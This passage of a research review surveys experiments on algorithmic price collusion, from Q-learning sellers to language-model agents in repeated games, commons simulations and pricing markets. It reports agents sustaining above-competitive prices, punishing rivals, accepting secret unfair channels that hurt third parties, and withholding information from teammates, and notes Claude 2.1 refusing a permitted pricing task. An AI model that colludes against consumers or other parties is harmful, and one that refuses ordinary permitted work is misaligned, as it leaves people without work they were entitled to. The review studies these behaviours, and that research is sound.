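In their best-known test, Calvano and colleagues forced one program, after its strategy had settled, to cut its price for a single round and then let it return to that strategy. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the other dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Calvano and colleagues never observed permanent retaliation. Each program occasionally cuts its price at random during training, and if retaliation had been permanent, the first such cut would have trapped both at low prices.

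### The time it takes

With moderate settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*, calculates that this would take more than three years at 30 price changes an hour, the most Amazon's seller interface allowed. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, object that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away is worth only 0.6 per cent as much as the same profit now, so a firm that discounted this way would place almost no value on a cartel that starts after 850,000 rounds.

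Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train their software in a simulation before using it. They chose Q-learning because it is simple to analyse, and they expected other methods to learn faster. According to *Algorithmic Collusion: A Critical Review* (2021), Hettich found that sellers with neural networks learned to collude sooner, though they eventually earned slightly lower profits. Prices stayed a little above the competitive level even with ten firms. The objection that learning takes too long is therefore strong against the original programs, but much weaker against the method in general.

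The same review reports a test of a neural-network seller against an ordinary Q-learner, in which the faster learner exploited the slower one and the two did not collude. This supports another point made by den Boer and colleagues, which is that both firms in the standard simulation use the same algorithm, settings and price list, and start at the same moment. Yet the first alternative pricing rule does better than that algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues think that firms would need an explicit agreement to become so closely synchronised, which would already be illegal. Two firms that buy the same software from one vendor could become partly synchronised without an agreement, but they would still have to keep using a program that a simpler one outperforms.

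### High prices from failed learning

A Q-learning seller learns only from what it earned at the price it charged. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared such sellers with ones that also calculate, after each round, what every other price would have earned. In the same simple market, sellers that made this calculation could end up at competitive prices, while those that learned only from their own choices could come close to the monopoly price. The difference came from how the programs learned. A seller that never calculates what a price cut would earn may keep charging a high price because it hasn't learned that a lower one would earn more.

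In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin found that programs that operate batteries quickly reached seemingly collusive decisions without communicating. They argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. If exploration fades too early, a price cut that had bad results a few times keeps its low estimated value because the program never tries it again. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites work in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude.

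Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if punishment sustains it. As *Learning to Charge More* summarises their terms, collusion is spurious if the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, their reply to Asker and colleagues, argues that the crucial difference lies in how the programs explore. A program can explore mechanically if all its entries start out much too high. Each price it tries then does worse than its entry suggested, so the program lowers that entry and moves on to the next price. Calvano and colleagues accept that high prices reached in this way can be spurious, but maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

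In their own 2020 simulations, the programs colluded almost perfectly when the researchers started the table with very high entries and switched off random exploration. The highest prices thus came from the kind of exploration that the researchers now regard as unreliable.

The evidence for genuine collusion is better in markets where theory predicts a specific pattern. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, uses a market in which sellers cannot tell whether a rival or weak demand caused a low price. In economic theory, colluding sellers must then start a price war in both cases, since otherwise they could cheat and blame weak demand. Given enough time, the programs learned to do this, and their price wars were harsh at first and then faded. Other researchers trained sellers with neural networks in a market with limited stock and a known last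 round, where reasoning backwards from the end rules out collusion. These sellers still colluded and punished price cuts.

Calvano and colleagues expect firms to replace programs that price high by mistake. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that a program that reaches high prices without threats need not perform badly. If the paper is right, this spurious collusion could also last in real markets, and regulators would have less reason to distinguish it from collusion sustained by threats.

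### Whether the price war is a punishment

The response to a forced price cut remained the main evidence that Q-learning sellers punish each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of programs, which they trained for two million rounds and then froze to examine the finished tables. The result held up, with the rival's price falling in 1,013 pairs and prices returning to their earlier levels in 98 per cent of all pairs.

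Next they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. This helps the rival and gives it nothing to retaliate against, but in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as they had after a forced cut. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same market. Taken alone, the finding doesn't rule out a punishment scheme, because such a scheme may respond to any departure from the usual price. But cutting prices in response to a rise is odd behaviour for sellers trying to keep prices up.

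With frozen tables, researchers can start a pair from each of the 225 situations and track the prices. In 89 per cent of pairs, every starting point led to the same final price or the same cycle of prices. Calvano and colleagues found nearly the same thing in 92 per cent of sessions, and took this to mean that the programs reliably resume cooperation after a price war. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the recovery is not evidence of forgiveness, since these pairs would return to the same prices after any disturbance. Even tables they filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time, though they took longer.

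Calvano and colleagues had considered that the return to high prices might be purely mechanical. They pointed out that after a small forced cut, both sellers went below the cut price before they recovered, which a system drifting back to rest should not do. The rival's price also falls too regularly to be an accident of random entries. So training seems to produce a low-price response, but this response may not be what keeps the prices high.

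To do that, it would have to make undercutting unprofitable. Undercutting for one round lost money in 92 per cent of the pairs, much as in the original experiment. But a seller that undercuts would not have to return to its old strategy after one round. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible strategy against each rival's frozen table, and it raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. At least one seller could gain in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. They conclude that the high prices last because the programs never try the more profitable strategies.

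They also matched the programs with a rival that charges a high price until somebody undercuts it and then charges the competitive price forever. Seventy-seven per cent of the programs undercut it within four rounds, losing a high price they could have kept. The researchers could write working punishment rules by hand into a table of the same size, so the table itself was not the obstacle.

These results seriously weaken the claim that the programs deter each other, but don't settle it. No seller in a market could calculate the best plan, because it would need to know its rival's whole table, and the rival would have to stop learning. The results also depend on how long the programs train. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their strategies had settled, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few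 to show how much further it might fall. Calvano and colleagues had reported that in about half of their sessions neither program could do better against the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe this check covered only a single changed move, and that a longer plan could still do better.

### A new rival

Calvano and colleagues found that programs that had learned to collude did so much less when first paired with new partners, even though those partners had also learned to collude. The collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way as the programs adapted to each other, in less than a tenth of the original 850,000 rounds. At 30 price changes an hour, a tenth of that would still take almost four months, during which the firms would earn less.

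Programs paired with strangers do not recover high prices when learning is switched off. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices, whereas Calvano and colleagues measured profits. With their own partners, the frozen programs set prices 67 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but with strangers only 13 per cent of the way. Prices were just as low between strangers that had previously settled on the same price. Each program had learned how to return to that price with one particular partner, and the method differed between pairs.

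Melting Pot was designed to find this weakness. A new competitor or a replaced program would break up the collusion until the sellers learned again. But this gives only limited protection if the sellers keep learning. When programs trained from the start in a market where one seller came and went at random, the index was below 0.60 but still far from zero.

### What a simulated market can establish

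A simulation can prove that something is possible. These experiments showed that sellers can hold prices up without communicating or even understanding what a cartel is, which was open to dispute before. The Q-learning programs had only a table of numbers and their own profits to go on. Researchers can also read every entry in the table, force any move and swap any partner, which they could never do with real firms. This access has helped the debate over punishment progress.

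These simulations can't show how often such collusion happens in practice, because the researchers choose the algorithm. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. Choices that look purely technical can also change the result a great deal. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offered the sellers 200 prices instead of 15 and trained them for the same time, prices ended up only 23 per cent of the way to the monopoly level, down from 64 per cent. Calvano and colleagues tested most complications one at a time and did not include lasting changes in one firm's costs, which would force a rival to work out whether a price cut was an attempt to undercut it or just the result of lower costs.

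The results for Q-learning do not automatically apply to agents built on language models, and only data from real markets, such as petrol retailing, can show whether customers are already paying more. Simulations could still help in individual cases. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market. Given the results with new rivals, the authority would also need the competitors' programs in the state they had reached in the market, because a program that had colluded for years might show no sign of it when tested against an unfamiliar one.

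## Language models in repeated games and shared-resource experiments

A language model is already trained when it starts a game, whereas a Q-learning seller starts with no prior knowledge. If the model cooperates, it may have a lasting tendency to do so from its training, which should also appear in other games. Or it may be reacting to the wording of the prompt or repeating a textbook answer, in which case its score in one experiment is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

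### Current models in the prisoner's dilemma

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which measure cooperation. The standard prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the two bidding firms faced (5, 3, 1 and 0). The prompt used neutral letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect", listed all earlier moves and stated that the game would last ten rounds. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent of moves for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

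| Cooperation rate | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 71.5% | 56.2% | 1.5% |
| After the opponent cooperated | 92.8% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
| After the opponent defected | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| In the tenth and last round | 56.9% | 0% | below 2.7% |

Opus 4.6 came close to playing Tit for Tat. Gemini 3 Pro also reciprocated, but it always defected in the last round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its opponent did. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent).

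Affonso suggests that the larger Claude models may treat cooperation as an end in itself, because they keep cooperating in a last round where it cannot benefit them. The figures fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the models reciprocate without taking the end of the game into account. A model that reciprocated at Opus 4.6's usual rates would cooperate in 57 per cent of last rounds if its opponents had cooperated in about 60 per cent of ninth rounds. Affonso concedes that the models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round.

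The overall rates also depend on the opponents. Nine models, including all the Claude Sonnet and Opus models, played only against fixed programs such as Tit for Tat, and only once per combination. The other 16 also played each other. The choice of opponents hardly affects the rate of a model that always defects, but the rate of a model that reciprocates depends on how its opponents play. This difference in opponents could partly explain the gap between the small Claude Haiku models (about 40 per cent) and the larger Claude models (69 to 72 per cent).

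The comparison across generations is sounder, because the small models all played under the same conditions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A firm moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defections rise from about 50 to 94 per cent of moves, which is not quite double. Affonso mistakenly warns that the new agent would defect 33 times more often. The paper is a single-author preprint whose trial counts don't add up, so small differences in it deserve little weight.

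Models cooperate far less when they meet only once and are told to maximise their own points. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models on four social dilemmas under these conditions. The five newer models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, defected almost every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

They then changed the rules in ways that make cooperation rational even for selfish players, and measured the average payoff on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The average was 0.07 in the unchanged games and 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time. (In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the formula from the bidding example puts the threshold for sustaining cooperation at 50 per cent.) The average was 0.70 when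 players could let a mediator choose their move based on how many players had delegated to it, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts to pay each other for particular moves.

Reputation worked much less well. When players met a new partner every round and could see that partner's record, the score was only 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when they could also see the records of the partner's earlier partners. In theory this extra information should help, because players can use it to tell whether a past defection was a justified punishment. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

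### Earlier models and evolving populations

Many of the newer experiments build on *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played against each other and against simple programs. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and badly in games that require coordination. GPT-4 was especially unforgiving. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), once the other player defected, GPT-4 defected in every later round, even if the other player cooperated from then on. This is the permanent retaliation rule from the bidding example.

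The coordination problem was a game in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one, like a couple who want to go out together but disagree about which concert to attend. Over many rounds, the fair solution is to take turns. When asked, GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate, but it didn't use that prediction when choosing its own move. Akata and colleagues improved its play by having it predict the other player's move before choosing, so the failure was one of coordination rather than selfishness.

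In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes let successful strategies spread through a population of agents. The agents played a game in which one can give up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. The better-scoring half of each generation survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies in their prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents developed much more cooperation than Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and GPT-4o agents cooperated least. Only the Claude agents benefited when they could also give up some of their own resources to punish others. Results varied between runs of the same model, which suggests that a few early moves can determine how a population develops.

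For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments that included models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and classic programs such as Tit for Tat. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round, partly so that the models could not rely on memorised play. Each developer's models had a distinct style: Google's exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this ruined them, and Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive.

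*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated another evolutionary study with four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt favoured cooperation.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Li and Shirado (2025) reported that models trained to reason step by step cooperated less than models that answered directly, and punished free riders less. They called this "calculated greed", meaning that a model that works out its payoffs defects because defecting gives it a higher payoff. If they are right, cooperation should decline as developers train models to reason better.

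In Tewolde and colleagues' one-off games, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash defected with reasoning switched on or off, and a small Qwen model defected without reasoning. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text from earlier reasoning models, so that models without reasoning have learned the same habits. Affonso tested two small models with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate differed by no more than a percentage point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 per cent of moves without extended reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it. Switching on reasoning thus seems to change little in current models, although the training that produces reasoning models may have made them all less cooperative in one-off games.

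Reasoning may also help models respond to the particular game they are in. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the partner's strategy had the largest effect on reasoning models' choices, and that these models had more similar cooperation rates than models without reasoning. It also tested both kinds of model in the harmony game, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma except that cooperation is the best move whatever the partner does. Reasoning models cooperated almost every time, while models without reasoning were more often misled by the resemblance.

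Selfish reasoning can still damage a team whose members share a goal. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents on such a team could help each other at no cost, but some withheld information. In their private notes, they treated each request as an opportunity to bargain. GPT-5-mini proposed to swap one piece of information for another, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the others' requests first. The notes may only be rationalisations of choices the models would have made anyway, but similar notes appeared in run after run.

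### Fisheries and pastures

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, agents sharing a resource must first work out how much they can safely take. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a test of this called GovSim. Five copies of one model fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, as in the earlier example, but the stock regrows every month instead of every year. They choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. They can each catch 10 tonnes a month without shrinking the stock, but it collapses if it falls below 5 tonnes. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for shepherds sharing a pasture and factories sharing a river.

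Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs in each of the three settings. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40, Qwen-110B in 20 and GPT-4 in 6.7, while the other ten models never did. Llama-3-70B emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Its agents caught an average of 20 tonnes each, when a year of careful fishing would have given them 120 each.

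Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models failed because they could not think through the long-term effects of their actions on the group. When the researchers asked models individually for a sustainable catch, they were right at most 30 per cent of the time. Models that were better at working out the safe limit from what they expected the others to do also lasted longer in the game. Greed doesn't explain these failures well, since even a selfish agent loses by them.

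The four best models overused the resource by 22 per cent more when the researchers removed the discussion between agents. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one, much as fishing communities do. These agreements sometimes broke down when a new agent joined. When an agent instructed to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

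The researchers also tried a form of moral reasoning in which an agent considers what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a statement to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and groups lasted four months longer on average. However, the statement gave agents the sustainable limit, which most models failed to calculate correctly themselves, so the improvement may be due more to the number than to the moral idea.

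Newer models do better in an easy fishery. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a variant where an agent drops out for good if it can't cover a fixed need of 7 units per round. With plenty of fish, groups got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 21 of 40 runs (52.5 per cent). This rose to 30 of 40 (75 per cent) when the agents could also write binding laws as short programs and vote on them. The gain is suggestive at best, because it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The figures are not comparable with GovSim's, since Rehm's agents needed only 35 units a round in total from a lake that could yield 50.

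When the lake's yield fell to 28 units, only one run in 40 ended without starvation, despite the laws. A group could have survived by expelling a member. The agents often proposed laws to do this, but passed only 1.6 per cent of those whose preview named the member to be expelled. With extended reasoning, 11 of 40 groups survived without starvation, all by reducing their membership. Another 11 groups survived without extended reasoning when they started with a common reserve of 100 units, and ten of these kept all five members.

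Leaders can help too, depending on their values. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim and report that groups with elected leaders survived 128.6 per cent longer than groups without leaders. But the candidates had personalities, from altruistic to competitive, that ordinary members lacked. In eight-agent groups of GPT-4o, the lake lasted 5.8 of 6 cycles under a permanent leader instructed to value the group's reward, 4.5 under elected leaders, 1.9 with no leader and 1.1 under a permanent competitive leader. Elections therefore seem to help mainly by keeping bad leaders out, and the agents did tend to vote for candidates who wanted to preserve the lake. Unequal power can itself be harmful, however. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), agents with equal power kept a shared pool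 of money near its maximum, but the pool collapsed earlier and more often in groups with more unequal power.

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, also tested negotiation in plain language. Entrants submitted agents that had to bargain and solve collective problems with unfamiliar partners, while another language model ran the game. Smith and colleagues (2025) reported that the agents were far from cooperating reliably, especially where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

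### Agreement without instruction

Groups of agents can also settle on a common choice without being told to. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random and had both pick a name from a list. A pair earned points if the names matched, and each agent had information only about its own recent encounters. The whole population still came to use one name. Some populations also tended to settle on particular names even though single agents showed no preference for them, so testing the agents one at a time would have missed the bias.

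De Marzo and colleagues tested ten Claude, GPT and Llama models without rewarding agents for matching, according to Öz (2026) in a ScienceAlert news report, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, each saw what all the others had chosen and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds. Most models tended to pick the more popular option. A lead of 52 to 48 could therefore grow, because each agent that joined the majority made the next more likely to join.

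The researchers found that one number per model, which they call the majority force, determines how strongly its agents follow the majority. The same mathematics that describes how atoms in a magnet line up also gives a group size beyond which agreement becomes extremely unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

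This is conformity rather than cooperation, because no agent gives anything up. It could make cooperation easier by getting a group to agree on one rule, such as which side to pull over to for an ambulance. But agents that follow the majority would also adopt a bad convention if the majority did, and De Marzo warns that groups of individually well-behaved agents could get stuck in one.

### An offer of secret cooperation

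In these experiments, cooperation mostly benefited everyone in the game. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) instead tested whether agents would team up against the other players in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge faces a higher risk of elimination. The other game was a text version of Cleanup, with its apples and polluted river.

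One agent was offered a tool, either a private channel to a partner or private strategic hints, and was told that it was secret and unfair to the others. The agent could decline without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed. Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time, while the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

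When the offer described the same tools as private and exclusive, without calling them unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49 per cent of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, behaved similarly. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0 and 16 per cent. Claude's refusals were not a clear sign of fairness, because it also turned down useful tools that were open to every player.

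Most models still accepted most offers when the researchers dropped the instruction to maximise survival and points, or when the offer did not come from the game's designer. But GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14 per cent of the time after the first change, and the channel only 52 per cent of the time after the second. This gives some support to the objection that accepting the designer's help in a game about lying is just playing the game, although GPT-4.1 often acknowledged the unfairness while accepting.

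Zeng and Rudzicz measured the effect on play only in four small open models. In Liar's Bar, partners with a private channel challenged other players' claims in 30.7 per cent of cases, down from 97.6, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. Nearly three-quarters of their messages contained promises not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped earning points. These results show harm to third parties. However, the hints in Liar's Bar explicitly told the partners to spare each other, so only the private-channel condition tests whether agents make such a pact themselves.

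### Stable dispositions or responses to wording

Models behave differently even when given the same prompt. GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 received identical rules, and neither the wording alone nor differences in their opponents can explain the wide gap in how they responded to cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros likewise found that each developer's models kept the same style of play across tournaments.

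But a developer's models don't seem to keep the same style for long. OpenAI's models were the trusting ones in that 2025 tournament, while Affonso found two small OpenAI models among the least cooperative. A style is specific to one version of a model, so a firm would have to test again after every upgrade.

Even within one version of a model, small changes to the prompt can affect behaviour more than switching models does. Rehm had agents vote on a fixed law that would remove the voter from the group, and approval ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent depending on a single sentence added to the prompt. Appeals to the community raised approval most. According to *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin.

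The number of past rounds a model sees also affects how often it cooperates. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 per cent when it saw 80, while two other models stayed at or near 100 per cent throughout. In another dilemma, Llama-4-Scout, one of those two models, always cooperated with no history, almost never with one or two past rounds, 99 per cent of the time with three, and never with five. No plausible disposition would produce this pattern. The models answered without reasoning in these tests, and the paper reports that they behaved less erratically when they reasoned first.

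The evidence that models are remembering textbook play is more indirect. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that its frequency in training text may be one reason. In less familiar games, GPT-5.2 and two other models often defected in the first round, even when the players would meet again. Models can probably still recognize a game with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 when neutral letters replace "cooperate" and "defect". Results from the harmony game, however, are evidence against pure recall in reasoning models, because these models changed their play when the payoffs changed.

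To separate the two readings properly, researchers would have to give many models the same game in many wordings and check whether the models rank in the same order each time. Affonso planned variants with different cover stories, goals and personalities but did not run them at scale. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checks of this kind and describes one for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, which keeps the payoffs fixed and varies only the persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of the memory.

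## Language models that set prices and bid in laboratory markets

To measure how wording affects prices, Fish and colleagues changed a few phrases in the sellers' instructions and kept the market the same. They reused the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. In two-thirds of the runs they multiplied all amounts by 3.2 or 10, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers. The prices below are scaled back. The researchers gave each agent the past prices, its own cost, sales and profits, and a price above which nobody would buy. They did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was a program.

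The researchers first tested whether five models could set a sensible price without a competitor. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of its three runs.

### Two prompts that differ in a few phrases

Both prompts encouraged the agent to explore different pricing strategies. One, here called the profit prompt, also told it not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other, the undercutting prompt, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times and measured prices over the last 50 rounds.

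Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt they averaged 1.69, about halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With the profit prompt they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' joint profit came close to the monopoly level. The extra phrase about undercutting seems to have changed what the agents concentrated on. It gave them no new knowledge, because agents with the profit prompt, when asked, said in all 20 trials that a price below the competitor's would sell more.

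Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when the two sellers had different prompts. In the last case, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less than its rival and earned more.

The wording of the prompt also affected profits in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should push their bids up to its full value and their profit down to zero. Each agent earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value when the prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6 per cent when the reminder was that higher bids win more often.

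In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so a much more capable model still priced well above the competitive level. Profits averaged 27.2 per seller, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. This gives a collusion index of 0.43, lower than the 0.55 GPT-4 had reached with the undercutting prompt. If both sellers had steadily charged 1.79, the index would have been 0.89, so in at least some runs the prices must have been unequal, unstable or high enough to reduce the sellers' profits. The researchers tested only the profit prompt, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4 was.

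### Replacing an agent's reasoning

Agents with the profit prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. This could explain their higher prices, but a model's written reasoning may have little to do with its choices. Fish and colleagues tested whether the two were linked using a method they call implantation, which works only on subjects that researchers can reset.

The researchers returned to a finished run at an early point, just before one of rounds 2 to 13. They replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, taken from another agent's notes, and erased the rest of its notes. The agent then chose a price again. Repeating this with three such sentences, 42 runs, two agents per run and 12 rounds produced 3,024 new prices, which were on average 0.039 higher than the prices the agents had originally set in the same rounds. With sentences about undercutting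 instead, prices were 0.038 lower.

The researchers erased the notes in both versions, so the erasure cannot account for the 0.077 price difference between the versions, which is about a sixth of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The implanted sentences had the most effect when they went against the prompt. The sentences about price wars raised prices by 0.058 with the undercutting prompt and by 0.020 with the profit prompt, perhaps because agents with the profit prompt were already avoiding price wars.

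This is good evidence that what the agents write influences what they charge. It is weaker evidence that fear of price wars keeps prices high at the end of a run, because the test measured a single price at a time, and only in the opening rounds. Also, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans explicitly mentioned price wars, though nearly all of these were about avoiding one.

### Whether price cuts bring retaliation

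Fish and colleagues also looked for the punishment that the stricter definition of collusion requires. They estimated how each agent's price during ordinary play depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round. With the profit prompt, an agent charged about 0.01 less after its rival had charged 0.10 less. With the undercutting prompt, it charged only 0.002 less. The agents also changed their prices slowly, so a response lasted several rounds. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme.

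This punishment would be very mild. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.68. At the estimated rates for the profit prompt, the other would eventually come down to about 1.76. The seller that undercut would then earn 0.339 per round instead of 0.323, according to the market's demand formula. The average could hide harsher reactions to large cuts. Agents may also avoid cutting prices because they expect retaliation that would never come.

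Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, but with the undercutting prompt the average price was slightly below the competitive level. The agents reacted more strongly to their rival's last price with the undercutting prompt than with the profit prompt, the reverse of what Fish and colleagues had found. A stronger immediate response to price cuts therefore doesn't explain the profit prompt's higher prices, at least in this model.

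### Patience, information and the number of sellers

The sellers in these experiments were nearly identical. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* studies sellers that differ, mostly using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. In another condition, they gave one seller less access to its competitor's past prices.

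| Sellers | Price lift over the competitive price |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that no longer learns | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that still learns | 8% |
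| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The theory of repeated games predicts the direction of most of these results. In the simple market model with identical products, sellers can hold the monopoly price only if their discount factor is at least 0.67 when there are three of them, or 0.75 when there are four. Sellers that behaved as if their discount factor were about 0.7 would collude in groups of two or three and fail in larger ones, much as these agents did. The match is rough because the agents had a time horizon instead of a discount factor, and the researchers' model allows for imperfect substitutes.

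But the theory predicts a sharp boundary, while the results are gradual. If one seller is too short-sighted to resist undercutting, the other has no reason to keep its price up. A mixed pair should therefore end at the competitive price, but these pairs stayed 10 per cent above it. Four sellers also partly succeeded in keeping prices up. Larger groups take longer to find a common price, which may explain why the number of sellers matters more simply than the threshold does. Three agents needed noticeably longer than two, and five had not found a common price by the end of the experiment.

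The rise from 22 to 36 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that three sellers colluded better than two. Adding a seller with a distinct product lowers the competitive price and raises the price that a monopolist owning all the products could charge. In Fish and colleagues' market, the monopoly price is 31 per cent above the competitive price with two sellers and would be 46 per cent above it with three. Lifts of 22 per cent with two sellers and 36 per cent with three would therefore cover similar shares of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

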